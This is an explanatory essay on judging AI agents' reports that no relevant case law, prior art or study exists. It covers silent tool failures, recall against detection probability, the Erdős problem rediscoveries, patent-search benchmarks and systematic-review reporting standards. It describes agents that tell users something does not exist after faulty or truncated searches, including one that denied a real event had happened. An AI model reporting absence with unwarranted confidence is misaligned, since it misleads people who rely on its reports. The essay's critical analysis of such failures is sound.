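# Checking AI claims that no relevant evidence, precedent or prior art exists

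## What a report of "nothing found" claims and how such searches fail

A negative report is a searcher's statement that it found no relevant item, or that none exists. Much professional work depends on such statements. A lawyer needs to know if any court has decided a point the other way, a patent applicant needs to know if anyone has already published the invention, and a team planning a clinical trial needs to know if anyone has already run it. AI agents, language models that call search tools repeatedly and write up the results, now do some of this searching. Whoever receives their negative reports must decide whether to rely on them.

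The following three examples are invented. A law firm asks an agent for appellate decisions that refuse to enforce a certain arbitration clause, and the agent replies that there is no contrary case law. An inventor asks for prior art on a hinge for folding screens, and the agent replies that none exists. Prior art is anything publicly available before a patent's filing or priority date that bears on whether the invention is new or inventive. A hospital pharmacist asks whether anyone has studied two drugs together in kidney patients, and the agent replies that there are no studies.

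### Three claims in one sentence

Each of these replies could mean that a particular query returned nothing (the query claim), that a particular collection holds nothing relevant (the collection claim), or that nothing relevant exists (the existence claim). The agent can observe only whether the query claim is true. To infer the collection claim, it must assume that the query would have matched any relevant item in the collection. To infer the existence claim, it must also assume that the collection includes all the sources, dates, languages and kinds of item that the question covers. If a Korean trade catalogue showed the hinge ten years ago, a query of a patent index could return nothing, and the index could hold nothing relevant, but the existence claim would still be false.

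*“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, an essay of August 2026, gives a real example of that last gap. A sweep of the author's websites listed 454 published posts, and neither of two draft articles was among them. The listing showed what was online at that moment but not whether the drafts had ever been public, and one of them described its own accidental release. A complete collection can justify a "no" when it covers everything the question asks about, a condition that *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states formally.

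A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one. If the agent names a contrary decision, the lawyer can open it and soon see whether it is real and contrary, and how the agent found it hardly matters. A negative report gives the lawyer no document to open, so they can only examine the search and ask whether it would have found a contrary decision if one existed. The wording of the report is little help, because a broken search can produce the same confident sentence as a sound one, and that sentence will sometimes be true. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for agents that work with an organisation's records, scores the search as well as the answer. One of its questions asks whether anyone wrote a post-mortem for a certain incident. The agent must correctly answer "no" and must also have looked in the places where the post-mortem would have been.

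### Where a search loses an item

An existing item reaches the user only if the source contains it, the query matches it, no filter or cut-off excludes it, and the agent opens it and recognizes that it is relevant. A failure at any of these steps is enough to produce a false negative.

An index may lag behind publication, leave out a class of document, or lack paywalled items, and an agent often gets no sign of these gaps. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that most search tools return their top-ranked passages whether or not any of them answers the query. For each of 557 questions, they removed every passage that could answer it from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, replied "unknown" or similar to at most 2% of the questions, though it was often right from memory. Qwen3-32B did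 so for 21% of the questions in one set and 41% in the other. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. These errors are false discoveries, the opposite of false negative reports, but they are relevant to negative reports too, because an agent that writes "no studies" after using such a tool has usually seen a full page of results and judged them all irrelevant.

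Queries miss items that describe the same thing in other words. The inventor's hinge may appear in an old patent as a "pivot assembly". More searching does not reliably fix this. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire a research project, gave agents a retriever whose first 100 results contained 70% of the relevant papers. The agents found almost none of the remaining 30% with their own searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on one corpus and found that neither the number of searches nor the amount of text read explained their accuracy. The agents found useful evidence early or not at all. A long list of queries is therefore weak reassurance if they all use similar words.

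Filters and cut-offs cause the losses that are hardest to notice. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes an agent that was asked to verify an event. It searched a chat workspace, got zero results and told its user that the event had never happened, when in fact it had. One query had a person's display name, spaces included, in a field that expected an ID, and the service returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query produced so much output that it overflowed to a file, which the agent never opened. The agent had run a control query to confirm that the tool worked, but the control did not use the faulty filter and so could not expose it. The agent reported an existence claim when it had only a query claim about a filter that nothing could match.

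This is one person's account of an unnamed system, but others have measured the same mechanism. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls a failure "unsignalled" when a tool returns a success status with empty, truncated or corrupted content. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a commercial people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error either time. They then sent malformed values to services from 27 vendors. All 111 malformed requests returned an error where the service declared its accepted values in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently where only a sentence in the documentation described those values.

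Li and colleagues also studied how twelve language models handled these failures. In the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, the models told the user that nothing existed 41% of the time, and 28% of the time they did so without any hedge. In 11 runs the model retried with another term, but no retry recovered a record. The 41% applies only to searches that had already failed, on a task chosen because its vocabulary was partly undocumented. The same experiment on two other vendors produced no silent empty results. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used for the experiment, but similar faults have been found elsewhere. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a database, and found at least one silent fault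 in 11 of them.

The most common fault in that test was an ignored filter, which returns too many records and so is less likely to cause a false "none". Shortened pages are more likely to cause one. Six of the 14 APIs that Dip and colleagues could test for this returned fewer records than the program had requested, without an error. The pharmacist's one relevant study may be among the missing records. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) give an example from EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, where an agent claimed that a capped set of results was complete. They confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific tools. They had picked those tools because the documentation already hinted at faults, so the results illustrate what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

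An agent can also fail to open a relevant item that appears in its search results. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an agent that ran 64 searches for a musician without opening a page and answered with the rapper Tyler, the Creator, when the correct answer was the Ghanaian highlife artist Gyedu-Blay Ambolley. In a failed run from *VisDocAgentBench* (2026), the agent did not examine the target document, which ranked 34th in its final search. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces a run in which the result list included three of the four pages with the needed evidence, but the agent twice fetched sections of another page. These are single cases, and each ended in a wrong answer. A more cautious agent might have reported that it found nothing, but it would still have missed the item.

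Finally, an agent may retrieve a relevant item and not recognise it as relevant. For one query in *ScholarCatalyst*, the retriever ranked two relevant papers first and fifth. Two agents retrieved both papers in their first search, but one agent kept only one of them in its final ranking and the other kept neither. Irrelevant text makes this problem worse. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was given the needed evidence along with growing amounts of irrelevant text. Its accuracy fell even though the evidence was always in its input. In the law firm's case, an agent could overlook a decision that never uses the client's terms but whose reasoning undermines the clause.

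*DeepResearch-Slice* calculates the probability of a correct answer as the chance of retrieving the evidence times the chance of using it once retrieved. The same multiplication applies to all five points. If an item has an 80% chance of getting past each point, given that it got past the earlier ones, its chance of reaching the user is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though no single part of the search looks bad.

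### Recall, detection probability and what a miss is worth

A negative report depends on the search's detection probability, *d*, which is the chance that the search would have found at least one relevant item if any existed. This is because one contrary decision is enough to make "no contrary case law" false. Published tests of AI searches mostly give recall instead, which is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Recall can be low. The best of seven deep research agents in *TaxoBench* (2026) retrieved 20.92% of the papers that experts had cited.

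Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that at least one relevant item exists. A negative report can then come about in two ways. Either an item exists and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or no item exists and the search correctly came back empty, which has probability 1 − *p*. (This assumes that a search never reports an item when there is none, which is reasonable if someone opens the positive findings and discards the bad ones.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability that something exists after a negative report is the share of the first way in the total:

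P(exists | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the pharmacist puts *p* at 0.3. Out of 100 questions like hers, 30 have a relevant study and 70 have none. A search with *d* = 0.8 finds a study for 24 of the 30 and misses the other 6, so 6 of its 76 negative reports, or about 8%, are false. With *d* = 0.32, the search misses 20.4 of the 30, and about 23% of its negative reports are false. The starting probability matters as much as the search. If the law firm has good reason to expect a contrary decision and puts *p* at 0.7, a negative report from the search with *d* = 0.8 still leaves a 32% chance that one exists.

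The formula is easy to apply, but *d* is hard to estimate. Whenever *d* is above zero, finding nothing lowers the probability that something exists, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally, as Elliott Sober has argued. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) replies to Sober with an example that shows the difficulty of estimating *d*, in which an expedition looks for an intermediate fossil. Everyone can agree that the expedition will almost certainly find nothing if the creature never lived. The chance of finding nothing if it did live, 1 − *d*, depends on how such creatures fossilise and where the expedition digs, and reasonable people will disagree about it. They may therefore agree that finding nothing is evidence against the creature's existence but disagree about how strong that evidence is.

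Strevens sets aside the expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields, because its failure to find anything is no evidence at all. The same is true of the search by the agent in the chat workspace. No record could match its malformed filter, so *d* for that query was zero, and the search should not have changed the probability that the event had happened.

Detection probability can be much higher than recall when several relevant items exist, because the search needs to find only one of them. If there are three, and the search finds each independently with probability 0.32, it misses all three with probability 0.68³, or about 31%, so *d* is about 0.69. With *p* = 0.3, the probability that something exists after a negative report is then about 12%, compared with 23% when there is only one item to find. A negative result from a search with poor recall may therefore be decent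 evidence that no large literature exists. It is much weaker evidence about the hinge, where the only relevant item could be a single old patent and *d* would be no higher than the chance of finding it.

The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, and often they are not. A wrong date filter, a database that does not cover the field, or a query in the wrong vocabulary can hide all three studies at once. Suppose a bad filter makes the search miss every item in 60% of cases, and in the other 40% the search finds each item with probability 0.8. The chance of finding any given item is still 0.32, but the chance of missing all three is now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2³, or about 60%, nearly double the figure under independence.

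Different agents can also fail on the same query. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for academic paper search, ran three agents on 1,111 queries. On 20 of them, all three failed to retrieve any relevant paper, although they had gone through an average of 895, 613 and 408 candidates. That is under 2% of the queries, and some of the 20 failures may be bad luck on questions with few relevant papers. But the benchmark's analysis suggests that the agents searched in the wrong direction and dropped constraints from the question. Such errors can make a search miss every relevant paper, however many there are.

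## The view that a capable AI search is good evidence of absence

The simplest reason to accept a negative report is trust in whoever did the search. When an experienced law librarian reports that there is no contrary case law, a lawyer will often rely on that without repeating the search, and an AI agent with a good enough record could earn the same trust. On this view, the best agents are very likely to find relevant material on most questions if it exists, so when one finds nothing, the material probably doesn't exist.

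### Published solutions that people had missed

The best evidence for the view comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had been trying ChatGPT for literature checks and gave it one of the open problems. It "just told me there was a reference," he recalls in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more open problems and partial solutions to another 11. OpenAI announced the ten full solutions in October 2025.

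An "open" label on Bloom's site is a kind of negative report. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, quote a description of the label as meaning, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In ten cases, then, a language model found something after a person had searched and found nothing. If an agent can find items that specialists missed, its failure to find anything should be stronger evidence of absence than theirs.

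The success also has a plausible explanation. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, credit the model with searching for the core idea of a problem instead of its wording, so that it can find a result that another field states in its own vocabulary. A search that does this well would find the inventor's hinge under "pivot assembly". Half of the 14 authors work at OpenAI, but anyone can check the ten solutions by opening the papers.

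The comparison makes GPT-5 look somewhat better than it should, because one mathematician's internet search is easy to beat. Visitors to the site had been correcting its labels by hand for some time. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had rediscovered or verified a years-old proof.

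Benchmarks also show large gains. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and measured how many of the works in each paper's reference list a search could recover from the rest of its text. Their baseline sent keyword queries, written by a language model, to three scholarly indexes. Its recall never passed about 15%, even with 100,000 results. Their improved pipeline started with such queries, then followed the reference lists of the papers it found for up to three steps and ranked everything it had collected by relevance. Every version of this pipeline reached a recall above 80% within its first 10,000 candidates.

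Sahu and colleagues also argue that authors' reference lists are a poor answer key. When they had a language model rate how relevant each cited work was to the paper citing it, only 51% of 9,204 human citations were rated moderately relevant or better, compared with 86% and 88% for equally long lists from the two best ranking methods. Many of the low-rated citations were to standard tools, such as the PyTorch software library, that a paper uses but is not about. Authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as those ranking methods to select a paper that shares an author with the citing paper. The relevance ratings come from a single model, and Sahu and colleagues have not yet checked them against human judgments. The ranking methods also used the same texts as that model (the full citing paper and the candidate's title and abstract), so their high scores may partly reflect agreement between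 similar methods.

For a negative report, the relevant works that a reference list omits matter more than the irrelevant ones it includes. For *ScholarCatalyst*, 184 researchers checked candidate lists for their own papers and judged 35.1% of the candidates they had not cited to be genuine inspirations. A recall figure based on citations ignores such papers. It will still be about right if a search finds them as easily as the cited ones, but it will be too high if they are harder to find.

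The 80% figure is also for a pool of 10,000 candidates, which nobody would read in full. The papers in the benchmark have about 37 scored references each, so the pool contains roughly 30 of them, or one in every 330 candidates. The best version of the pipeline had a recall of 52% in its first 1,000 results and 22% in its first 100. The 22% figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads 100 abstracts before reporting "no studies".

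Following references finds only works cited by a paper the search has already found, and since papers mostly cite earlier work, it leads backwards in time. It works well for recovering the reference list of a finished computer science paper, but it would help the pharmacist less if her one relevant study came out last month or had never been cited. Sahu and colleagues note that they have not tested the pipeline on biomedical papers.

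### Proofs that turned out not to be new

The ten rediscovered solutions show that GPT-5 can find what people miss, but not how often it misses things. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the other open problems had published solutions that the model failed to find. Later work on the same list provides some of this information.

On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had on its own solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked the site's members to put more effort into searching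 the literature, as Quanta Magazine recounts.

An AI system had already found the 1977 solution. From 2 to 9 December, Feng and colleagues had run Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open, and it had identified problem 333 as already solved. So a search that could find the paper existed, but Barreto and Price did not rely on it. The strength of a negative report as evidence depends on how likely the search actually used was to find existing work, and that likelihood may be much lower than for the best search available.

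Feng and colleagues list three more cases like problem 333. For problems 281, 397 and 1026, people announced an AI-assisted result as new and then learned that the literature already contained a solution. When the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about problem 728, which Barreto and Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, he noted that in most earlier cases someone later found a solution in the literature. Nobody had found one for problem 728, though people had found similar results with similar proofs.

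The Aletheia project shows how much work it takes to establish that a result is new. The agent returned 212 answers that its own checking step considered potentially correct. Human mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them, and they found 137 to be wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. That left 13 problems, which Feng and colleagues sorted by novelty:

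| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found that the literature already contained a solution | 5 |
| Produced its own solution, after which human auditors found an earlier one | 4 |
| Produced a solution to the whole problem that appears to be new | 2 |
| Produced a solution to part of the problem that appears to be new | 2 |

Feng and colleagues' count of new results fell from nine to four as they investigated further, consulted outside experts and published a first version of their paper. They attribute every reduction to difficulties in untangling the literature, not to mathematical errors. They describe this investigation as the longest and hardest step of the project and call their final count an upper bound on novelty.

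Nine of the 13 problems therefore already had a published solution, and Aletheia identified it in five cases, which suggests a detection probability of about 56%. This estimate is very rough because the project aimed to resolve problems rather than specifically to find old solutions, the sample is only nine problems, and some of the other 687 problems may also have been solved already. Still, 56% is far below the detection probability the view requires.

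Some of the older solutions were in places where few people would look. Problem 1089 is answered by a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 1947, Marshall Hall published an example that disproves the conjecture in problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. People found Hall's example without AI. A search for the problem by name would probably miss all three.

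Feng and colleagues suspect that the overlap with older work is so common because the AI solutions are simple. Mathematicians may have found the same results years ago and thought them too minor to publish, or published them as special cases of something more general. If nine in 13 is a fair guess at the chance that an AI-solved problem of this kind already has a published solution, then a search with a 90% chance of finding such a solution would still leave an 18% chance that one exists after finding nothing. The inventor may be in a similar position, because a simpler hinge is more likely to have been made already and so needs a better search.

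An AI system may also have learned an earlier result without being able to name its source. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four rediscovered solutions and found no sign that it had copied them from the literature. But they could not rule out that it had learned them indirectly during training, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism". If it did learn them this way, its inability to cite an earlier source would be weak evidence that none exists.

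The answers also vary with how people put the question. Bubeck and colleagues describe how the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes the model wrongly reported that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca then started a new session with an easier version of the equation, for flat space. The model solved that, and when he repeated the original question it gave the right answer. This was a calculation rather than a literature search, but a capable model confidently reported an absence, and a different sequence of prompts reversed its answer.

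### Recall in patent searches

Patents allow a more systematic test because patent offices and courts keep records of the earlier documents that counted against an invention. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models with four agent programs, which give a model its task and carry out its tool calls. One model did not run with one program, which left 27 combinations. All used the same commercial patent search service.

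Two of the tasks resemble the inventor's question. In the 80 novelty cases, the agent received a description of an invention and had to find earlier patents that anticipate it. The correct answers were "X references", documents that an examiner considers enough on their own to defeat a claim's novelty or inventiveness. In the 80 invalidity cases, the agent received a granted patent and had to find the documents that figured in an official decision on its validity.

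Among combinations that finished every case, recall ranged from 5.7% to 42.3% in the novelty cases and from 4.6% to 55.0% in the invalidity cases. The lowest scores overall, 1.1% and 0.8%, are misleading because those combinations left most of their cases unfinished, and Hu and colleagues counted each unfinished case as zero. The next table shows six of the combinations that finished every case. The "any found" columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent found at least one document from the answer key.

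| Model and agent program | Novelty: recall | Novelty: any found | Invalidity: recall | Invalidity: any found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, Codex | 42.3 | 86.3 | 33.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Hermes | 21.6 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 19.4 | 52.5 | 28.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Hermes | 31.0 | 62.5 | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Code | 11.8 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 48.8 |
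| Kimi K3, Codex | 5.7 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

Knowing which model did the search is not enough to tell how good the search was. Claude Opus 5 recovered 28.7% of the invalidity documents with Claude Code and 55.0% with Hermes, using the same search service. Hermes was not always the better program, since GPT-5.6-Sol's invalidity recall was only 10.3% with Hermes, compared with 31.8% with Claude Code. In the novelty cases, GPT-5.6-Sol did better with Hermes. These invalidity differences are not small, but minor differences elsewhere in the table mean little, because with 80 cases sampling error alone puts a margin of about 11 points either way on a percentage near 50.

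The "any found" figures are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a detection probability. In the novelty cases, the best combination found at least one document 86.3% of the time and missed everything in 11 of 80 cases. In the invalidity cases, the best one missed everything in 26 of 80. Suppose the inventor initially puts the chance that prior art for the hinge exists at 30%. If the hinge is like the benchmark's novelty cases, a negative report from GLM-5.3 with Codex would reduce this to about 6%. One from Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code would reduce it to 17%, and one from Kimi K3 with Codex only to 27%.

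Some combinations seem to have stopped early. GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex found at least one document in 27.5% of the novelty cases, whether its first 10 or first 100 results were counted. This would be expected if the agent usually returned a short list. Qwen3.8-Max with Codex rose from 35.0% to 51.3% over the same range.

Agents also failed to flag some relevant patents they had retrieved. In a third task, the agent had to say which existing patents a product might infringe, and the answer key came from court cases in which a judge had found infringement. GPT-5.6-Sol with the program OpenClaw retrieved 68.3% of these patents on average but labelled only 47.4% as high risk. A user who read only the high-risk list would miss the other patents the agent had retrieved. The drop was much smaller for Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, from 75.2% to 72.5%.

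The results were worst for design patents, which protect a product's appearance. The agent received an image and had to find similar registered designs. No combination found even one of the listed designs in more than 5% of the 80 cases. If the inventor asked whether anyone had registered a similar-looking hinge, a negative report from a search with a 5% detection probability would lower the chance that one exists from 30% to 29%.

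All these figures may make the agents look worse than they are, for three reasons. Hu and colleagues work for PatSnap, a company that sells patent search and may benefit if general-purpose agents look weak at it. The agents had only one search service, so a low score may partly reflect the service rather than the agent. The answer keys may also be incomplete, and an agent that found a damaging patent no examiner had cited would get no credit for it. On the other hand, the benchmark tests only searches of patent collections, so its scores don't cover prior art published elsewhere.

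### Why average recall does not settle one question

Suppose a supplier tells the law firm that its agent has an average recall of 50%. The agent could reach that average by finding half of the relevant decisions on every question. It would then never wrongly report that there is no contrary case law, because it would always find some. But an agent that finds every relevant decision on half of the questions and none on the other half has the same average recall, and its detection probability is only 50%.

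The possible range is easy to work out. Let *R* be average recall and *H* the share of questions on which the search finds at least one relevant item, and suppose that each question has *n* relevant items. Whenever the search finds anything, its recall on that question is at least 1/*n* and at most 1. When it finds nothing, its recall is 0. Averaging over all the questions gives

*H*/*n* ≤ *R* ≤ *H*

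so *H* lies between *R* and *nR* (and cannot exceed 1). With three relevant items per question and an average recall of 30%, the search could find at least one item on anything from 30% to 90% of the questions. If each question has only one relevant item, *H* equals *R*.

In the invalidity cases of PatentAgentBench, GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex had slightly higher recall than Kimi K3 with Claude Code (26.4% against 25.8%), but it found at least one document in only 33.8% of cases, compared with 45.0% for Kimi K3. A user who chose between them on recall would pick the system more likely to miss every document. If the hinge has only one piece of prior art, the 42.3% recall of GLM-5.3 with Codex is a better estimate of its chance of finding that document than the 86.3%. After a negative report, the chance that prior art exists would then be about 20% instead of 6%.

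Even a well-measured *H* is an average over many questions, so it may not fit a user's particular question. Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code found at least one listed document in 52.5% of novelty cases, 48.8% of invalidity cases and 5.0% of design cases. Pooling the three sets gives about 35%, which is not accurate for any of them. For a question known to concern a design, the design figure is the better estimate.

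Often no benchmark has separately measured the differences that matter. If half of the pharmacist's questions are easy for the agent, with a detection probability of 95%, and half are hard, with a detection probability of 5%, the average is 50%. If relevant studies exist for 30% of the questions of each kind, about 18% of the agent's negative reports will be false overall, but the rate will be 2% for the easy questions and 29% for the hard ones. The overall rate is the right number for a hospital that wants to know how many false reports to expect in a year. It is also the best estimate the pharmacist has if she can't tell which kind of question she is asking. Usually, though, she has some idea how hard the question is. She may know that one of the drugs went by another name until recently, or that most of the research on it appeared in Japanese, and either fact should make her trust a negative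 report less than average.

Benchmarks also have a bias that more cases would not remove. A document is in the answer key because an author, an examiner or someone challenging a patent had already found it. Documents that nobody has found can't be in the key, and they are probably harder to find than the ones that are. Measured recall therefore tends to overstate how often a search finds the documents that worry the inventor most. Before someone noticed the remark in the 1981 paper, a benchmark built from Bloom's site would have listed problem 1089 as having no published solution and marked the answer "none" as correct.

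## The view that a negative report is as good as the record of the search

A benchmark score measures how an agent performs across many questions, but the pharmacist needs to know whether the one search done for her was any good. Systematic reviewers, who collect all the studies on a question and combine their results, have the same problem with human searchers, so they publish the search. A reader who can see which databases someone searched, with which words and on which day, can point out what is missing or run the search again. On this view, readers should trust a negative report as much as its search record justifies. That record consists of the queries, sources, dates, filters, result counts and documents opened, all logged as the search ran.

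### What reviewers write down

*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) is a 16-item checklist for reporting literature searches. It extends PRISMA, the most widely used reporting guideline for systematic reviews. Seven items cover where the reviewers looked: each database and its platform, any databases they searched together, study registries, websites and printed sources, the references they followed, the people they contacted, and any other method. Six cover how they searched: the full strategy for every source, limits such as language or date, ready-made filters, strategies borrowed from earlier reviews, updates, and the date of the last search. The other three cover peer review of the search, the number of records from each source, and the removal of duplicates.

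The most useful item for a negative report is the one on search strategies, which authors should include "copied and pasted exactly as run". A paraphrase leaves out the fields, word endings and operators that decide whether a record matches. The agent that searched a chat workspace with a display name in an ID field could have truthfully reported that it had "searched for messages from this person", and only the exact query would have shown the mistake.

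The record also needs the search date and any database limits. A limit to randomised trials, for example, depends on labels that indexers add. Rethlefsen and colleagues warn that indexing an article can take six months or more, so a search with that limit can miss a new trial. The date matters because MEDLINE, a large index of medical journals, added over 900,000 indexed citations in the 2018 fiscal year. Rethlefsen and colleagues' examples of good reporting include a note that the first five pages of Google results, 50 records, were screened by title. An agent's record needs the same detail, since "searched Google" could mean screening 10 results or 500.

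The checklist began as 405 candidate items from 61 sources, which surveys of experts, a consensus meeting and two rounds of public comment reduced to 16. Of the 163 experts invited to the first survey, 52 replied. PRISMA-S therefore reflects what experienced searchers think a reader needs, and isn't based on a test of whether searches reported this way find more. It only guides how a search is reported, so a report can follow it fully even if the search was bad.

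### A faulty query and a second reader

Someone still has to read the record of the search critically. Many reviewers have a second librarian check the query before anyone runs it, using a checklist called PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies). *Designing a framework for curriculum building in systematic review competencies for librarians* lists its six elements: translation of the question; Boolean operators (AND, OR and NOT) and proximity operators (which require words to appear near each other); subject headings (standard terms that indexers assign to a study); text words (the words the study's authors used); spelling, syntax and line numbers; and limits and filters.

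Suppose the pharmacist's agent ran this query, with drugA and drugB standing for the two drug names:

`drugA AND drugB AND ("kidney disease" AND dialysis)`

It returned nothing. But suppose the database contains a study called "Drug A with drug B in adults with renal impairment", whose record never uses the phrase "kidney disease" or the word "dialysis". The query has two faults. It lacks the synonym "renal", and it joins two alternative descriptions of the patients with AND where it needed OR, so it accepts only records that contain both. Run line by line, it might give these invented counts:

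| Line | Query | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drugA | 4,200 |
| 2 | drugB | 6,900 |
| 3 | "kidney disease" | 150,000 |
| 4 | dialysis | 120,000 |
| 5 | 3 AND 4 | 31,000 |
| 6 | 1 AND 2 AND 5 | 0 |

Two of the PRESS questions quoted in *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know* are whether the operators are correct and whether the search returns too many or too few records, with the count shown for each line. The counts show that line 5 has the wrong operator, because a line that combines alternatives with OR can't have fewer records than either of its parts, and line 5 has fewer than both. With OR it would contain 150,000 + 120,000 − 31,000 = 239,000 records.

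The missing synonym leaves no such trace. The second librarian has to know that doctors write "renal" as well as "kidney", and the text-word element prompts them to think of such variants. Peer review works less well when the missing word is a trade name or an obsolete term that neither librarian has come across.

Either fault alone is enough to hide the study. If the agent changes AND to OR but doesn't add "renal", the study still fails to match. If it adds "renal" as an alternative to "kidney disease" but still requires "dialysis", the study fails again. An agent that corrects one fault and reruns the query will therefore get a second zero, which looks like confirmation of the first. The study appears only when both corrections are in place:

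`drugA AND drugB AND ("kidney disease" OR renal OR dialysis)`

PRESS also includes a question about whether the NOT operator has removed too much. If the agent had added "NOT children" to focus on adults, it would have lost every study that mentioned both adults and children.

### How often others can repeat a published search

Published reviews often fall short of this standard. *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses* examined 99 meta-analyses of psychological treatments. Of these, 63 gave the full search strategy, but only 37 also gave the limits, dates and other details needed to repeat the search. *The case of the disappearing librarians* reports a higher rate in a different sample, where 163 reviews (78%) gave a Boolean strategy for a named database. Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021), in *A new method for testing reproducibility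 in systematic reviews*, cite a much lower figure from anaesthesiology, where only 10.5% of reviews presented a full strategy. Part of this spread probably comes from differing definitions, because a strategy for one named database is much easier to supply than every detail of every search.

Even when a search record looks complete, a second person may get different results. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, screened 300 reviews of health interventions and kept the 10 that met their criteria, which included reporting the full search for every database. Two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, independently reran the searches and could run 45 of the 46. Among the 43 with a published record count, the first specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches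 and the second's in 21. The specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches. They suspected that the discrepancies came from syntax errors, undisclosed fields and limits, and differences between platforms and their default settings.

These mismatches rarely changed the medical conclusions. Hamilton and colleagues found that after they corrected their own errors, none of the 10 meta-analyses changed direction or statistical significance. But this finding is limited reassurance about a negative report, because the people who repeated the meta-analyses worked from articles that the original reviewers had already found. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when a search misses a study. Even if a missed study would barely shift an average of ten others, it would make the pharmacist's report of "no studies" false.

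A search can also be repeatable and still be faulty. Anyone who ran the faulty kidney query on the same database would get zero results, and their agreement would show only that they had all made the same two mistakes.

### The courts' test for "no records"

US courts have settled on a similar approach to government records. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency, and a requester who is told that there are none can sue. In *Weisberg v. Department of Justice* (1984), a case about FBI records on the assassination of Martin Luther King, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the judge must decide whether the search was adequate, not whether further documents might exist. An adequate search is one reasonably calculated to find the requested records.

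The agency usually shows this with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an official who knows about the search. In 1980, in an earlier case that Harold Weisberg brought over the Kennedy assassination, the same court rejected affidavits that did not identify which files the FBI had searched or who had searched them. Without those details, Weisberg could not challenge the procedure. *Oglesby v. Department of the Army* (1990) set out what an affidavit needs: the search terms, the type of search, and a statement that the agency searched all files likely to contain the records. The State Department had searched only the system it considered most likely to have them. The court held that this was not enough unless the department explained why no other system was likely to produce records.

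The last requirement goes further than PRISMA-S, under which authors list the sources they searched but need not account for those they left out. An omitted source was the problem in *Valencia-Lucena v. U.S. Coast Guard* (1999), where the requesters wanted a ship's logbook. The Coast Guard reported an unsuccessful search but had not shown that it looked in a federal records centre in Georgia, where it had reason to think the logbook might be. The court sent the case back. An agent's record could look thorough and have the same gap, for example if the law firm's agent searched federal appellate decisions carefully but never opened a state database.

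The test decides whether an agency has done its duty, not whether the document exists. In *Iturralde v. Comptroller of the Currency* (2003), the court said that failing to find one particular document does not by itself make a search inadequate, since documents get lost and even a thorough search can miss them. That rule is fair for an agency with limited staff and a legal duty to make a reasonable effort. It is less useful to the law firm, because the client can still lose if the other side finds the contrary decision, even though a detailed account of a reasonable search may protect the firm from a charge of negligence.

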